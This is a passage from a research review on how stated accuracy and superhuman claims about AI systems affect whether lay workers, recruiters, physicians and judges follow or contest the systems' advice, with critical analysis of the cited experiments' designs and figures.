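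Hou and Jung produced algorithm appreciation in one experiment and algorithm aversion in the other just by changing the descriptions of the advisors. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed. In the experiments where Logg and colleagues found that lay people preferred algorithmic advice, the human advice came from other participants, while in many of the studies that found aversion, the human advice came from a physician or another expert.

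Hou and Jung also describe a 2018 study by Bigman and Gray that came closer to testing a superhuman claim. Participants generally preferred people to machines for making moral decisions, but they preferred "HealthComp", a computer system with a 95% success rate, to a Dr. Jones with a 75% success rate. This result concerned attitudes, however, and no one had to act on the system's advice.

A third experiment by Hou and Jung compared three descriptions of each kind of adviser. The figures show how far workers moved towards the advice.

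| Adviser | Description | Movement towards the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Group of experts with years of experience | 69% |
| Person | Worker who scored higher than most participants | 41% |
| Person | Randomly picked person | 44% |
| Machine | AI that scored higher than most participants | 61% |
| Machine | Randomly picked computer | 56% |
| Machine | Algorithm combining several workers' answers | 51% |

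Workers gave the experts significantly more weight than either of the other people. The differences between the three machines were not significant, even though the first description makes the mild superhuman claim that the AI beat most of the people who took the test. Taken at face value, this suggests that such a claim adds little beyond calling something a computer.

The evidence for that is weak, though. Only 129 of the 408 recruits passed the screening, because many failed an attention check or seemed to move the slider at random. That left about 43 people for each description, too few to reliably detect a difference of 10 percentage points. The first two experiments were also small, with 47 and 36 workers remaining from 120 recruits each.

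The results for human advisers still matter here, because a physician who reads that a system beats doctors learns about doctors as well as the system. If people weigh advice partly by how competent they think the humans are, the claim could lead physicians to give their own opinions less weight. Hou and Jung did not test this, because they described only other people, not the workers themselves.

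### The same chatbot with a better name

People often know a modern chatbot by its name and reputation but haven't seen an accuracy figure for their task. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) varied this kind of description. Each of the 162 online workers in the study used one of six models from OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. All six models are now out of date.

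Each worker first read a page with a model's name and ratings of its reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of the workers read about the model they were about to use, a third about a better model, and a third about a worse one. For example, a worker in the "oversold" group might read about GPT-5 and then use GPT-3.5.

Before using the model, workers given an exaggerated description of it rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.33 for those given an accurate description and 4.79 for those given an understated one. The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant. Underselling the model changed workers' opinion of it much more than overselling did.

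This may be because people already think highly of chatbots. Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on a chatbot from the start, and became more sceptical only when they saw evidence that it was wrong. In their last experiment, people sided with a chatbot 83% of the time and with a human adviser 65%. If that is typical, a superhuman claim about a familiar chatbot might now change behaviour less than accuracy figures did in 2019. It might have more effect for an unfamiliar system, such as a new program that reads scans.

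The workers in Morabito and colleagues' study then used their model to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job, and invent funny phrases from sets of initials (a high-scoring one for BLMPF was "Book Lovers Mourn Poor Films"). Afterwards, oversold workers lowered their ratings and undersold workers raised theirs, which narrowed the gap between the groups but did not close it.

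On the phrases, oversold workers' submissions were closer to the model's own wording, scoring 0.32 for similarity, where 1 means identical text, compared with 0.17 for undersold workers. Two thirds of the oversold workers had one of the weakest models, because only a weaker model can be described as better than it is, while two thirds of the undersold workers had one of the strongest. The gap in similarity could mean that people who expect more from a model edit its work less, but it could also reflect the difference in model quality.

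We can partly correct for this using the workers who had an accurate description. The oversold and undersold groups together used weak, middling and strong models in equal numbers, as did the accurately described group. If only the real model mattered, the accurate group's score should be close to 0.245, the average of 0.32 and 0.17. It was 0.149, so the description probably had some effect, unless the difference is due to chance.

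The meaning of the effect is less clear because the measure compares a submission with a whole message from the model, so copying one phrase from a long list scores lower than copying a short reply. Oversold workers sent shorter prompts. If they also got shorter replies, they would have scored higher without copying more than other workers.

Oversold workers also sent more messages while working on the phrases, and fewer of those messages built on the model's previous suggestions. Morabito and colleagues think these workers were repeatedly asking for something the model could not deliver. Rejecting an answer and asking for another is a way of contesting it, so high expectations might make people contest more when a system disappoints them. But weaker models may have needed more attempts. Workers given an accurate description fell between the other two groups in the number of messages they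 sent, as we would expect if only the real model mattered.

The quality of the finished work depended on the model actually used, and the model's description had no significant effect. GPT-5 graded the work, and its scores agreed only loosely with people's scores, though about as well as people agreed with one another. The grading could therefore have missed a small effect of the description.

None of these tasks tested whether workers caught errors. No one had planted a mistake for them to find, and an unfunny phrase isn't an error in the way a missed blood clot is. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people who believe they have a better model are more likely to accept a wrong answer from it.

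### Ratings and behaviour

Workers' opinions of the model improved when it met their expectations and when they became more confident working with it. The quality of the finished work did not predict how their opinions changed. A hospital that asks its doctors to rate a new system might therefore learn more about their expectations than about how well they work with the system.

In Yin and colleagues' experiments, workers who read a higher accuracy figure said they trusted the model more and also followed it more. In Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, higher confidence scores changed what people believed about the model's predictions but did not reliably change what they did.

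Morabito and colleagues suggest that the task matters. When a system gives advice that a person can accept or reject, trusting it more leads almost directly to a different answer. But a system that writes with a person produces text whether or not they trust it. A physician choosing between two diagnoses is deciding whether to accept advice, so the experiments on advice are the better guide to what the physician might do.

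Those experiments show that stating high performance can make lay people override a system less often. They provide much less evidence about other ways of contesting an answer, because workers judging hotel reviews or dates could accept or reject it but had no equivalent of ordering a scan or calling a senior colleague. Whether a high accuracy figure makes people skip such checks is probably a more important question for professionals, who can often check an answer before deciding. Researchers have also rarely tested descriptions of a system's performance on people doing their own jobs, though Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters is one exception.

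Following a system more can be good or bad, depending on how accurate the system is on the cases at hand. By the earlier estimate, seeing the 87% figure led Lai and Tan's workers to accept about 17 more verdicts out of every 100. If they couldn't tell right verdicts from wrong ones, about 15 of those were right and 2 were wrong, so accepting more helped. If the program had been right only half the time on the reviews they saw, seeing the same figure would have led them to accept about as many extra wrong verdicts as right ones. A skilled professional would probably do even worse, because the verdicts they would otherwise have rejected are more likely than average to be wrong.

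## What happens when professionals are told how good the system is?

The best evidence from people doing their own jobs comes from an experiment with recruiters. Those who had read that their AI system was about 85% accurate followed it more often, and spent less time on each application, than those who had read that theirs was 75% accurate. But the systems also differed in actual accuracy, so the descriptions may not have caused the difference in behavior. A survey of physicians and a small study of computer-game players also varied what participants were told about an AI, but neither isolates the effect of a claim any better.

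### The recruiters

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a working paper that the HBS AI Institute dates to 2022, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to screen candidates for a software engineering job. Each read 44 applications and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's math, so every decision had a right answer. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

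One randomly chosen group worked without AI. The other three each used a different AI system, and their instructions accurately described its recommendations as correct in more than 99%, about 85% or about 75% of cases. The 85% system was the best of the programs that about 400 software engineers had written for an earlier study, and the 75% system combined two middling ones. The near-perfect system passed on the right answers.

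Recruiters judged the first four applications alone and the next eight with the AI's help, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The results come from the remaining 32 applications, for which recruiters got no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. Each system's figure in the table is the average for recruiters without AI plus that system's estimated effect.

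| | No AI | 75% system | 85% system | Over 99% system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct interview decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Graded accuracy (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

The 75% system raised recruiters' graded accuracy scores by 0.29 points, and the 85% system raised them by only 0.08. The difference was borderline statistically significant (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustments for experience and early accuracy). For interview decisions, the gap was one percentage point and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52).

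The two measures differ because the graded one includes confidence. Its scores ran from 1 for an extremely confident wrong decision to 10 for an extremely confident correct one. One extra correct decision in every hundred could therefore raise the average by at most 0.09 points, less than half of the 0.21-point gap. Most of the gap must come from recruiters with the weaker system being more confident when right, less confident when wrong, or both.

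Recruiters with the 85% system spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, although the paper's title suggests that they stopped paying attention. The two AI groups differed in time because recruiters with the 75% system spent ten seconds longer than those with no AI. The two AI groups did not differ significantly in how often they clicked to reveal parts of an application, which was the other measure of effort.

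Dell'Acqua attributes the advantage of the weaker system to experienced recruiters, who made up 72% of the sample. Their graded accuracy rose by 0.29 points with the 75% system and 0.06 with the 85% system. Less experienced recruiters gained 0.12 and 0.07. But only 49 less experienced recruiters remained across all four groups, too few to show that experience made a difference.

### Missed errors and needless overrides

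Recruiters with the 85% system made 74% of decisions correctly, but would have made 85% correctly by accepting every recommendation. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, cites this loss and argues that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive.

We can estimate what kinds of mistakes recruiters made from how often they followed the AI and how often they were right, expressed per 100 applications.

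| | 75% system | 85% system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations rejected | 23 of 75 | 18 of 85 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 1 of 25 | 7 of 15 |

On these figures, recruiters with the better system accepted more errors but rejected fewer correct recommendations, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. However, the estimate for the 75% system looks too good, because people who are right 72% of the time on their own are unlikely to catch 24 errors out of 25. The 53% agreement figure also looks too low. If the recruiters' errors were independent of the system's, they would have agreed with it on about 61% of applications without seeing its recommendations. If the true figure was 61%, they accepted about 5 wrong recommendations and rejected about 19 correct ones, which is much closer to the other group. Either way, both groups rejected correct recommendations more often than they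 accepted wrong ones.

Participants with the near-perfect system received the strongest claim about accuracy. They read that the AI was almost always correct and saw it get all eight practice cases right. They still rejected about 15% of its recommendations, and every rejection was a mistake. Experienced recruiters gained less from this system than others did (11 percentage points against 17). No one had told participants how well recruiters usually do on the task, so the claim wasn't quite one of superhuman performance, though their first four results gave them a rough idea of their own accuracy.

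### How a better system could lead to more errors

Dell'Acqua's model shows how people could make more mistakes with a better AI even if they behave sensibly. The AI gives each candidate a score s between 0 and 1. The scores have probability density a·s^(a − 1) for good candidates and a·(1 − s)^(a − 1) for poor ones. The number a measures the AI's precision. When a = 1, good and poor candidates are equally likely to get any score, so the score is useless. As a increases, good candidates' scores cluster near 1 and poor candidates' near 0.

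If a share p of all candidates are good, a recruiter who sees the score s can use Bayes' rule to work out the probability that this candidate is good:

p·s^(a − 1) / [p·s^(a − 1) + (1 − p)·(1 − s)^(a − 1)].

The recruiter can then accept the more likely answer or investigate. A correct decision is worth 1, and investigating always reveals the truth but subtracts C. Investigating is therefore worthwhile only when the chance that the more likely answer is wrong is greater than C. This is the earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile, applied to a check that never fails.

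A more precise AI pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, so fewer candidates seem worth investigating. The recruiter makes errors only on candidates they don't investigate. Suppose half the candidates are good and investigating costs 0.1. The model then gives these results for 10,000 candidates.

| AI's accuracy alone | Candidates investigated | Errors by recruiter and AI together |
|---|---|---|
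| 50% | 10,000 | 0 |
| 75% | 8,000 | 100 |
| 85% | 4,900 | 159 |
| 90% | 3,200 | 145 |
| 98% | 600 | 45 |

With a useless AI, the recruiter investigates everyone and makes no mistakes. Errors increase as the AI improves, then fall once it is good enough to make few mistakes. The recruiter behaves reasonably throughout, because the effort saved outweighs the harm from the extra errors.

The recruiter's effort depends on how accurate they believe the AI is. Dell'Acqua proves that recruiters who underestimate the AI make fewer errors because they investigate more. By the same equations, a recruiter who has the 75% system but believes it is 85% accurate would investigate about 5,600 candidates and make about 480 errors. If the recruiter believed it was 98% accurate, they would make about 1,470. In this example, actually improving the system from 75% to 85% adds only 59 errors, while falsely claiming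 that improvement adds about 380.

These numbers depend on Dell'Acqua's simplifying assumption that investigation always reveals the truth. This assumption rules out cases where the AI is more accurate than the person, which are the cases a superhuman claim is about. The recruiters in the experiment were right only 72% of the time without AI, so their extra scrutiny could also lead them to override correct recommendations. The model therefore applies better to a doctor who can order a conclusive scan than to a recruiter who can only reread an application.

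### Was it the description?

Recruiters with the 85% system read a more flattering description and also received better recommendations. They would have learned little about the system's accuracy from the eight practice cases, because an 85% system gets about seven of eight right and a 75% system gets six. But over 32 more applications, recruiters with the weaker system would have seen more odd-looking recommendations, and might have slowed down regardless of the instructions. Yin and colleagues avoided this problem by showing everyone the same predictions, but no one has run their design with recruiters.

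Collins also compares the descriptions line by line and finds that they differed in wording as well as in the percentage. The better system was described as performing "very well" instead of "well", making "a few" mistakes instead of "some", and being right in the "vast majority" of cases instead of the "large majority". Collins suspects that any effect of the descriptions came from these words and none from the percentages. If so, an employer could keep the better system and describe it more soberly.

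Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, because the two treatments were so similar and the result was barely significant. The ten-second difference in time is much larger relative to its uncertainty, so it is the finding most likely to replicate.

### Physicians and a diagnostic tool

*AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) reports a survey of 372 Danish primary care physicians about hypothetical patients who might have a urinary tract infection. Physicians estimated the chance of infection, saw a test result and then revised their estimate. In the last three cases, the result came from a hypothetical AI tool together with a dipstick, a common urine test strip.

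Some physicians read that the AI tool detected 80% of infections and correctly cleared 60% of uninfected patients, while others read that the figures were 90% and 70%. After positive results, physicians who had read the higher figures raised their estimates of the chance of infection significantly more than the others did. After negative results, the two groups lowered their estimates by similar amounts.

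This is roughly how the physicians should have responded. If a patient has a 20% chance of infection, a positive result from the AI tool should raise it to 33% with the lower figures and 43% with the higher ones. A negative result should lower it to 8% or 3%, respectively, so the groups should differ less. Physicians therefore seem to pay attention to stated accuracy.

The comparison has the same kind of flaw as the one between recruiters. The physicians who read higher figures for the AI tool also read higher figures for the dipstick. They had also used the dipstick for the first six cases, while the others had used the AI tool.

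The first six cases were a cleaner experiment, and they suggest that stated accuracy alone doesn't determine how much physicians rely on a result. Huang and colleagues stated the same accuracy for the AI tool and the dipstick, and randomly assigned physicians to one or the other. Physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result but only 10.9 after an AI result. About a third of those with the AI tool hardly changed their estimates, compared with 7% of those with the dipstick.

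This caution affected treatment. Physicians who had planned to prescribe antibiotics were 15 percentage points less likely to drop the plan after a negative result if the result came from the AI tool. Physicians who cited the tool's accuracy or its access to more data were more likely to use it, while those who were sceptical of it or called it a black box were less likely to.

Like the radiologists in earlier experiments, the physicians showed correlation neglect, meaning that they counted the same evidence twice. In the last three cases, about half the physicians read that the AI tool had already taken the dipstick result into account. They changed their estimates by almost exactly as much as physicians who read that the two results were independent (a difference of 0.2 points, p = 0.90). A doctor may therefore respond to a headline accuracy figure but overlook the information needed to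 interpret it.

### Players who knew their opponent was superhuman

One study told people that an AI was superhuman, but they were video game players and the AI was their opponent. In *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) had 32 people play StarCraft II, a fast-moving strategy game. The participants ranged from beginners to players in the top 10% of their region at similar games. Some knowingly played a superhuman AI, some played one without knowing, and others played a human-level opponent. Afterwards they rated their trust in the opponent from 1 to 5.

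| Players facing a superhuman AI | Did not know | Knew |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 3.50 | 4.80 |
| Intermediates | 3.75 | 3.00 |
| Experts | 3.25 | 4.60 |

Trust was higher among the novices and experts who knew, but lower among the intermediates who did. However, the 32 players were spread over nine groups, an average of fewer than four per group. Chua and colleagues do not report the group sizes, but the novices' mean of 4.80 and standard deviation of 0.40 would fit five people, four answering 5 and one answering 4. With groups this small, one player's answer could account for the lower figure among intermediates.

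The trust question is also very different from the decisions professionals make. A doctor has to decide whether a diagnosis is correct, but players don't have to judge an opponent's moves that way. Players reported whether they wanted another match or would use the AI's insights to improve their own game, and someone might want a rematch because a superhuman opponent is exciting to play. Players at all three levels who knew about the AI's abilities also rated it as less fair, so a higher trust score did not mean that they accepted everything it did.

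Chua and colleagues' most striking results come from a Google language model answering as invented players. The simulated experts' trust rose from 1.70 to 4.35 when they learned that the AI was superhuman. When the model simulated people using a chatbot, the experts' trust fell from 2.05 to 1.35. But the instructions for one of those chatbot experts described a person "skeptical of overhyped claims" who becomes especially critical when an AI claims to surpass humans, so the model may have done little more than follow its instructions.

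Chua and colleagues also describe experienced players who decided the AI was unbeatable after learning it was superhuman, and tried to survive longer instead of trying to win. This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that a claim of superhuman performance discourages people from contesting a system. However, Chua and colleagues do not say how many players did this, or clearly separate the human players from the simulated ones.

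### The missing experiment

We know of no experiment in which researchers told working doctors, lawyers, auditors or judges that a system was superhuman and then recorded whether they contested its outputs. We also know of none that varied the stated accuracy of a system shown to lawyers, auditors or judges. A clean test would give professionals the same recommendations, some of them wrong, and vary only what they read about the system.

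An experiment on this question would also need a group that is told nothing about performance, and even that group might not start from a neutral position. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a set of experiments on how physicians learn from evidence that contradicts an AI, did not tell participants whether the AI had been tested. The researchers think participants probably assumed it had been validated and made no errors. If professionals often assume this, a claim of superhuman performance could do little to raise their opinion of a system, and an honest accuracy figure of 90% might make them contest it more than no figure would. By contrast, the workers in Lai and Tan's hotel-review study followed the program more when they were given an accuracy figure, even one of only 50%, but they had no professional experience of what an ordinary system can do.

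## How often do professionals contest wrong outputs?

In the studies below, physicians who received wrong advice on medical images gave a wrong answer in roughly half to four fifths of cases. The advice did not cause all of these errors, because many of the physicians would have been wrong without it. Physicians also rejected a good deal of correct advice. The studies did not vary what professionals heard about a system, but they show how often professionals contest outputs, which limits how much a claim of superhuman performance could discourage them from doing so.

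### Wrong advice on scans

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at such images but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis, which was correct for six patients and wrong for two. Participants read that the suggestions came either from an AI system called CHEST-AI or from a radiologist called Dr. S. Johnson. Both sources were described as performing "on par with experts in the field". Human experts had actually produced all the suggestions.

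Physicians could accept each suggestion or replace it with their own diagnosis. About 28% of the radiologists rejected both wrong suggestions, and another 28% accepted both. Among the other physicians, who were less specialized, 17% rejected both and 42% accepted both. These figures imply that radiologists accepted 50% of the wrong suggestions and the other physicians accepted 62%. The reported gap in accuracy between correct and wrong suggestions implies that radiologists rejected about 10% of the correct ones and the other physicians about 25%.

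*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a newly developed AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

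The radiologists had good reason to think the system was better than it was. It got its first 10 cases right, and a system that is right 70% of the time, as this one was from then on, would do that less than 3% of the time.

Unlike either set of figures above, a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, shows how readers did without advice. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, looking for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). On half the scans, the AI marked something harmless as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as unremarkable without the AI and only 23% with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%, while very experienced readers stayed at 63%. The false findings misled inexperienced readers, but those readers had already been suspicious of more than a third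 of these scans without the AI. With only three readers at each level, the differences between levels are uncertain.

### Would any wrong advice do the same?

Training in AI does not seem to stop professionals from accepting wrong outputs. In a trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians with such training scored 14 points lower when they received flawed AI advice. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the drop may be due to wrong information from any source rather than automation bias. A colleague's mistaken referral letter might mislead a physician just as easily.

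The X-ray experiment tests this objection, because the same wrong suggestions were labeled as coming from an AI for some physicians and from a human for others. The label made no significant difference to the physicians' accuracy, although radiologists rated the suggestions about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought an AI had made them.

This supports the objection, though Gaube and colleagues described both sources as equally good. They did not test a claim that the AI outperforms radiologists, which would present it as the better source. They also point out that physicians usually examine the patient's images themselves before asking a colleague for advice, whereas an AI system may show its answer first. AI advice could therefore do more harm in practice even if physicians find it no more convincing than a colleague's.

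Part of the dispute is over what "automation bias" means. If it means following automated advice instead of searching for evidence oneself, a wrong final diagnosis is not enough to show it, because the physician may have searched carefully and still been wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* defines it as accepting automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. A physician who overlooks signs on an X-ray because of an AI's suggestion would meet that definition, even if a colleague's suggestion would have had the same effect. To show that automation itself is responsible, researchers would need to compare AI advice with identical human advice and record how physicians search.

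### When patients' outcomes contradict the system

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians imagined treating 60 patients who had a fictitious disease. An AI had classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, physicians decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient recovered. They didn't have to interpret scans, and they received no information about the AI's accuracy.

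The AI's classification of patients had no bearing on their recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. Physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| | "High sensitivity" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients | Correct rating |
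|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average physician left about 13 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated. Giving them the drug would have produced six or seven more recoveries.

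Following the classification also made its errors harder to notice. Physicians in the first experiment treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients, which left only three untreated patients for comparison. This is a weaker explanation for missing the errors in the second experiment, where physicians left about 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and saw about 13 of them recover.

Lay volunteers had made the same mistakes in an earlier study. In the first experiment, physicians who rated the AI as more reliable did not follow its classification significantly more than others did, so a claim that improved their opinion of the AI might not have changed their decisions. But the task was artificial. Physicians could discover the error only by comparing outcomes across many patients, whereas a real patient's history or symptoms might contradict a label.

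### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

Under-reliance was a larger problem than over-reliance in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study by Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025). In the study, 223 dermatologists rated 24 skin lesions on a slider from 0 ("definitely benign") to 100 ("definitely malignant"). After rating each lesion, they saw the AI's rating and could change their own. The dermatologists knew that the AI was about 80% accurate, and it misclassified five of the 24 lesions.

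Dermatologists who were right kept their answer in 86% of cases where the AI was wrong. They switched to the right answer in only 10% of cases where they were wrong and the AI was right. Their overall accuracy rose from 64% to 65%, but would have reached 79% if they had accepted every recommendation.

In 1,953 of the 5,352 decisions, either the dermatologist or the AI, but not both, was right at first. The AI was right in 71% of these disagreements, close to the 68% we would expect if their errors were independent. Dermatologists changed their verdict in 11% of them.

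The scoring makes the dermatologists look somewhat more stubborn than they were. Küper and colleagues counted any answer between 41 and 60 as wrong. A dermatologist who moved from 25 to 35 when the AI correctly indicated cancer had given its answer some weight, but their score stayed the same. On average, dermatologists moved about a tenth of the way towards the AI's answer.

The dermatologists may also have overestimated their own accuracy, which would make keeping most of their answers seem sensible. The 80% figure described the AI's performance but not how often dermatologists are right on such images. A true claim that the AI outperformed dermatologists would have given them that comparison and might have led them to reject fewer of the AI's correct verdicts.

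Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, also asked for a first answer but found much more switching. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model system that cites medical sources. Physicians switched to CORA's answer in 64% of cases where they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own in 65% of cases where they were right and it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%.

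The citations seem to have strongly influenced whether physicians accepted CORA's answers. Physicians kept a right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the citations supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. They also switched to a correct answer more often when they thought the citations supported it (77% against 34%). But physicians judged the support themselves, so some may have found a citation convincing because they already agreed with the answer.

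Chanda and colleagues expect physicians with automation bias to accept nearly all advice, right or wrong, and conclude that the physicians they studied did not show this bias. Under this stricter definition, a system can badly mislead a physician in some cases without the physician having automation bias.

### How many of the errors were already there?

These two studies recorded first answers, so we can use their counts to reconsider the results for X-rays and mammograms. The first two columns of figures below show shares of the cases with wrong advice, and the last shows shares of the cases with correct advice.

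| Physicians and task | Final answer wrong after wrong advice | Gave up a right answer after wrong advice | Final answer wrong after correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, chest X-rays | 50% | Unknown | 10% |
| Other physicians, chest X-rays | 62% | Unknown | 25% |
| Inexperienced radiologists, mammograms | 80% | Unknown | 20% |
| Very experienced radiologists, mammograms | 55% | Unknown | 18% |
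| Physicians using CORA | 66% | 18% | 10% |
| Dermatologists, skin lesions | 56% | 7% | 30% |

The dermatologists who mostly disregarded the AI gave up a right answer in only 7% of the cases with wrong advice. Most of their other errors were ones they had made before seeing the advice. The first column of figures alone would make them seem about as over-reliant as the radiologists reading X-rays.

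Physicians must have made some of the errors on X-rays and mammograms that they would have made without the advice, so wrong advice misled them at most 50% or 80% of the time. The true figure could still be higher than 7% or 18%, because giving a first answer may itself have protected the dermatologists from bad advice.

### Radiologists and an AI that beat most of them

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied 227 professional radiologists who had seen something close to a superhuman claim. Before assessing chest X-rays, they learned that an earlier version of the AI had matched or surpassed board-certified radiologists on five conditions. They also saw its output for 50 example patients. Every participant received this information, so the experiment can't isolate its effect, but it shows that radiologists can give an AI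 too little weight even after seeing such a claim.

The results supported the claim, as the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants when measured against the combined opinion of five specialists. When radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve. It did improve when they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use.

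To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds).

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is if the disease is present than if it is absent. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would have b and d both equal to 1. The radiologists had a b of 0.26 and a d of 0.88.

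For example, suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, and the AI's prediction is eight times as likely if the disease is present as if it is absent. The radiologist should then put the chance at 67%, but with the estimated weights would put it at only 34%. Agarwal and colleagues call giving the AI's evidence too little weight "automation neglect", and use "automation bias" only for giving it too much.

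The radiologists also showed correlation neglect, treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own judgment even though both were based on the same X-ray. This did the most harm when the AI was unsure. If a disease is uncommon, an AI prediction of 30% may be well above average and look like evidence for the disease, but the radiologist may have already taken the same signs into account. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates when they should have lowered them.

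As a result, the AI's predictions helped radiologists who were uncertain but harmed those who were rightly confident that a disease was absent. Radiologists relied on the AI too little overall but too much in some cases, so persuading them to trust it more, or to trust it less, would not fix both mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Martin in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more from the AI.

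### Judges who overrule a risk score

Most evidence from real decisions comes from courts. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes what its researchers believe was the first real-world randomized trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges. At bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment score in randomly selected cases. The score is based on the defendant's age and criminal history, and comes with a recommendation either to release the defendant on a signature or to require cash bail.

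In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analyzed 1,891 of these hearings. Showing judges the recommendation raised agreement with it only from 69.9% to 75.5% of cases. Judges who saw it still overrode it in about a quarter of cases, and 70% of those overrides were more lenient than the recommendation.

Seeing the recommendations did not make decisions more accurate, and following them every time would have made decisions worse, so the judges' overrides should not be called under-reliance. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the system too often recommended cash bail for people who would not have committed a crime if released. In the large city that Angelova and colleagues studied, by contrast, overrides by most judges made outcomes worse.

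Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider research and found frequent overrides but no evidence that judges rely on algorithms too much. (They mistakenly give 70% as the agreement rate for judges who saw the score in the Dane County trial. That figure is for judges who did not see it.) In Virginia, an algorithm's sentencing recommendations influenced judges less over time. When judges there departed from the recommendations, Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences, so some overrides may have reflected prejudice instead of better information.

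Judges also had less reason than the radiologists to defer to their tools. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, reviews have rated pretrial risk scores between 0.64 and 0.73, while the X-ray AI scored 0.85, though the tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

### Why the results differ

Expertise explains some of the difference. On mammograms and brain scans, wrong advice misled beginners most. On chest X-rays, radiologists resisted wrong advice better than other physicians did and also accepted more of the correct suggestions, so they were better at telling good advice from bad. In Küper and colleagues' study, by contrast, the more experienced dermatologists switched slightly less often to right answers as well as wrong ones. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a medical degree alone gave no visible protection, and the skill that mattered was learning from a series of outcomes.

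People might contest a system's answer less if they see it first, since the physicians who gave up the fewest right answers had committed to an answer before seeing the system's. But the two studies of dermatologists used the same order and still found very different amounts of switching. CORA's written answers and citations were probably more persuasive than a position on a slider. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, order made no detectable difference to radiologists' accuracy. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Physicians could still have accepted errors more often in one order than the other, even though their diagnoses improved on average in both.

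Whether professionals contest an error also depends on whether they can see it in the case at hand. In the X-ray experiment, wrong suggestions were especially harmful when the disease was behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers often miss it. Physicians using CORA rarely accepted a wrong answer when they could see that its sources did not support it. The wrong classifications of patients were hard to spot because no single recovery could expose them. Extra information from the system doesn't necessarily make its errors easier to see. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, also described in *AI Consilium*, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

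The effect of stakes is the hardest to judge. The experiments with physicians put no patients at risk, and physicians might check more carefully in a hospital, or less carefully on a busy shift. A bonus of up to $120 for accuracy made no significant difference to how radiologists used the AI, but that is a small incentive compared with avoiding a missed cancer. The judges in Dane County were making real decisions and often overrode the system, but their system was also weak, so the trial doesn't show whether real consequences make professionals contest outputs more often.

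## Why might a superhuman claim discourage contesting?

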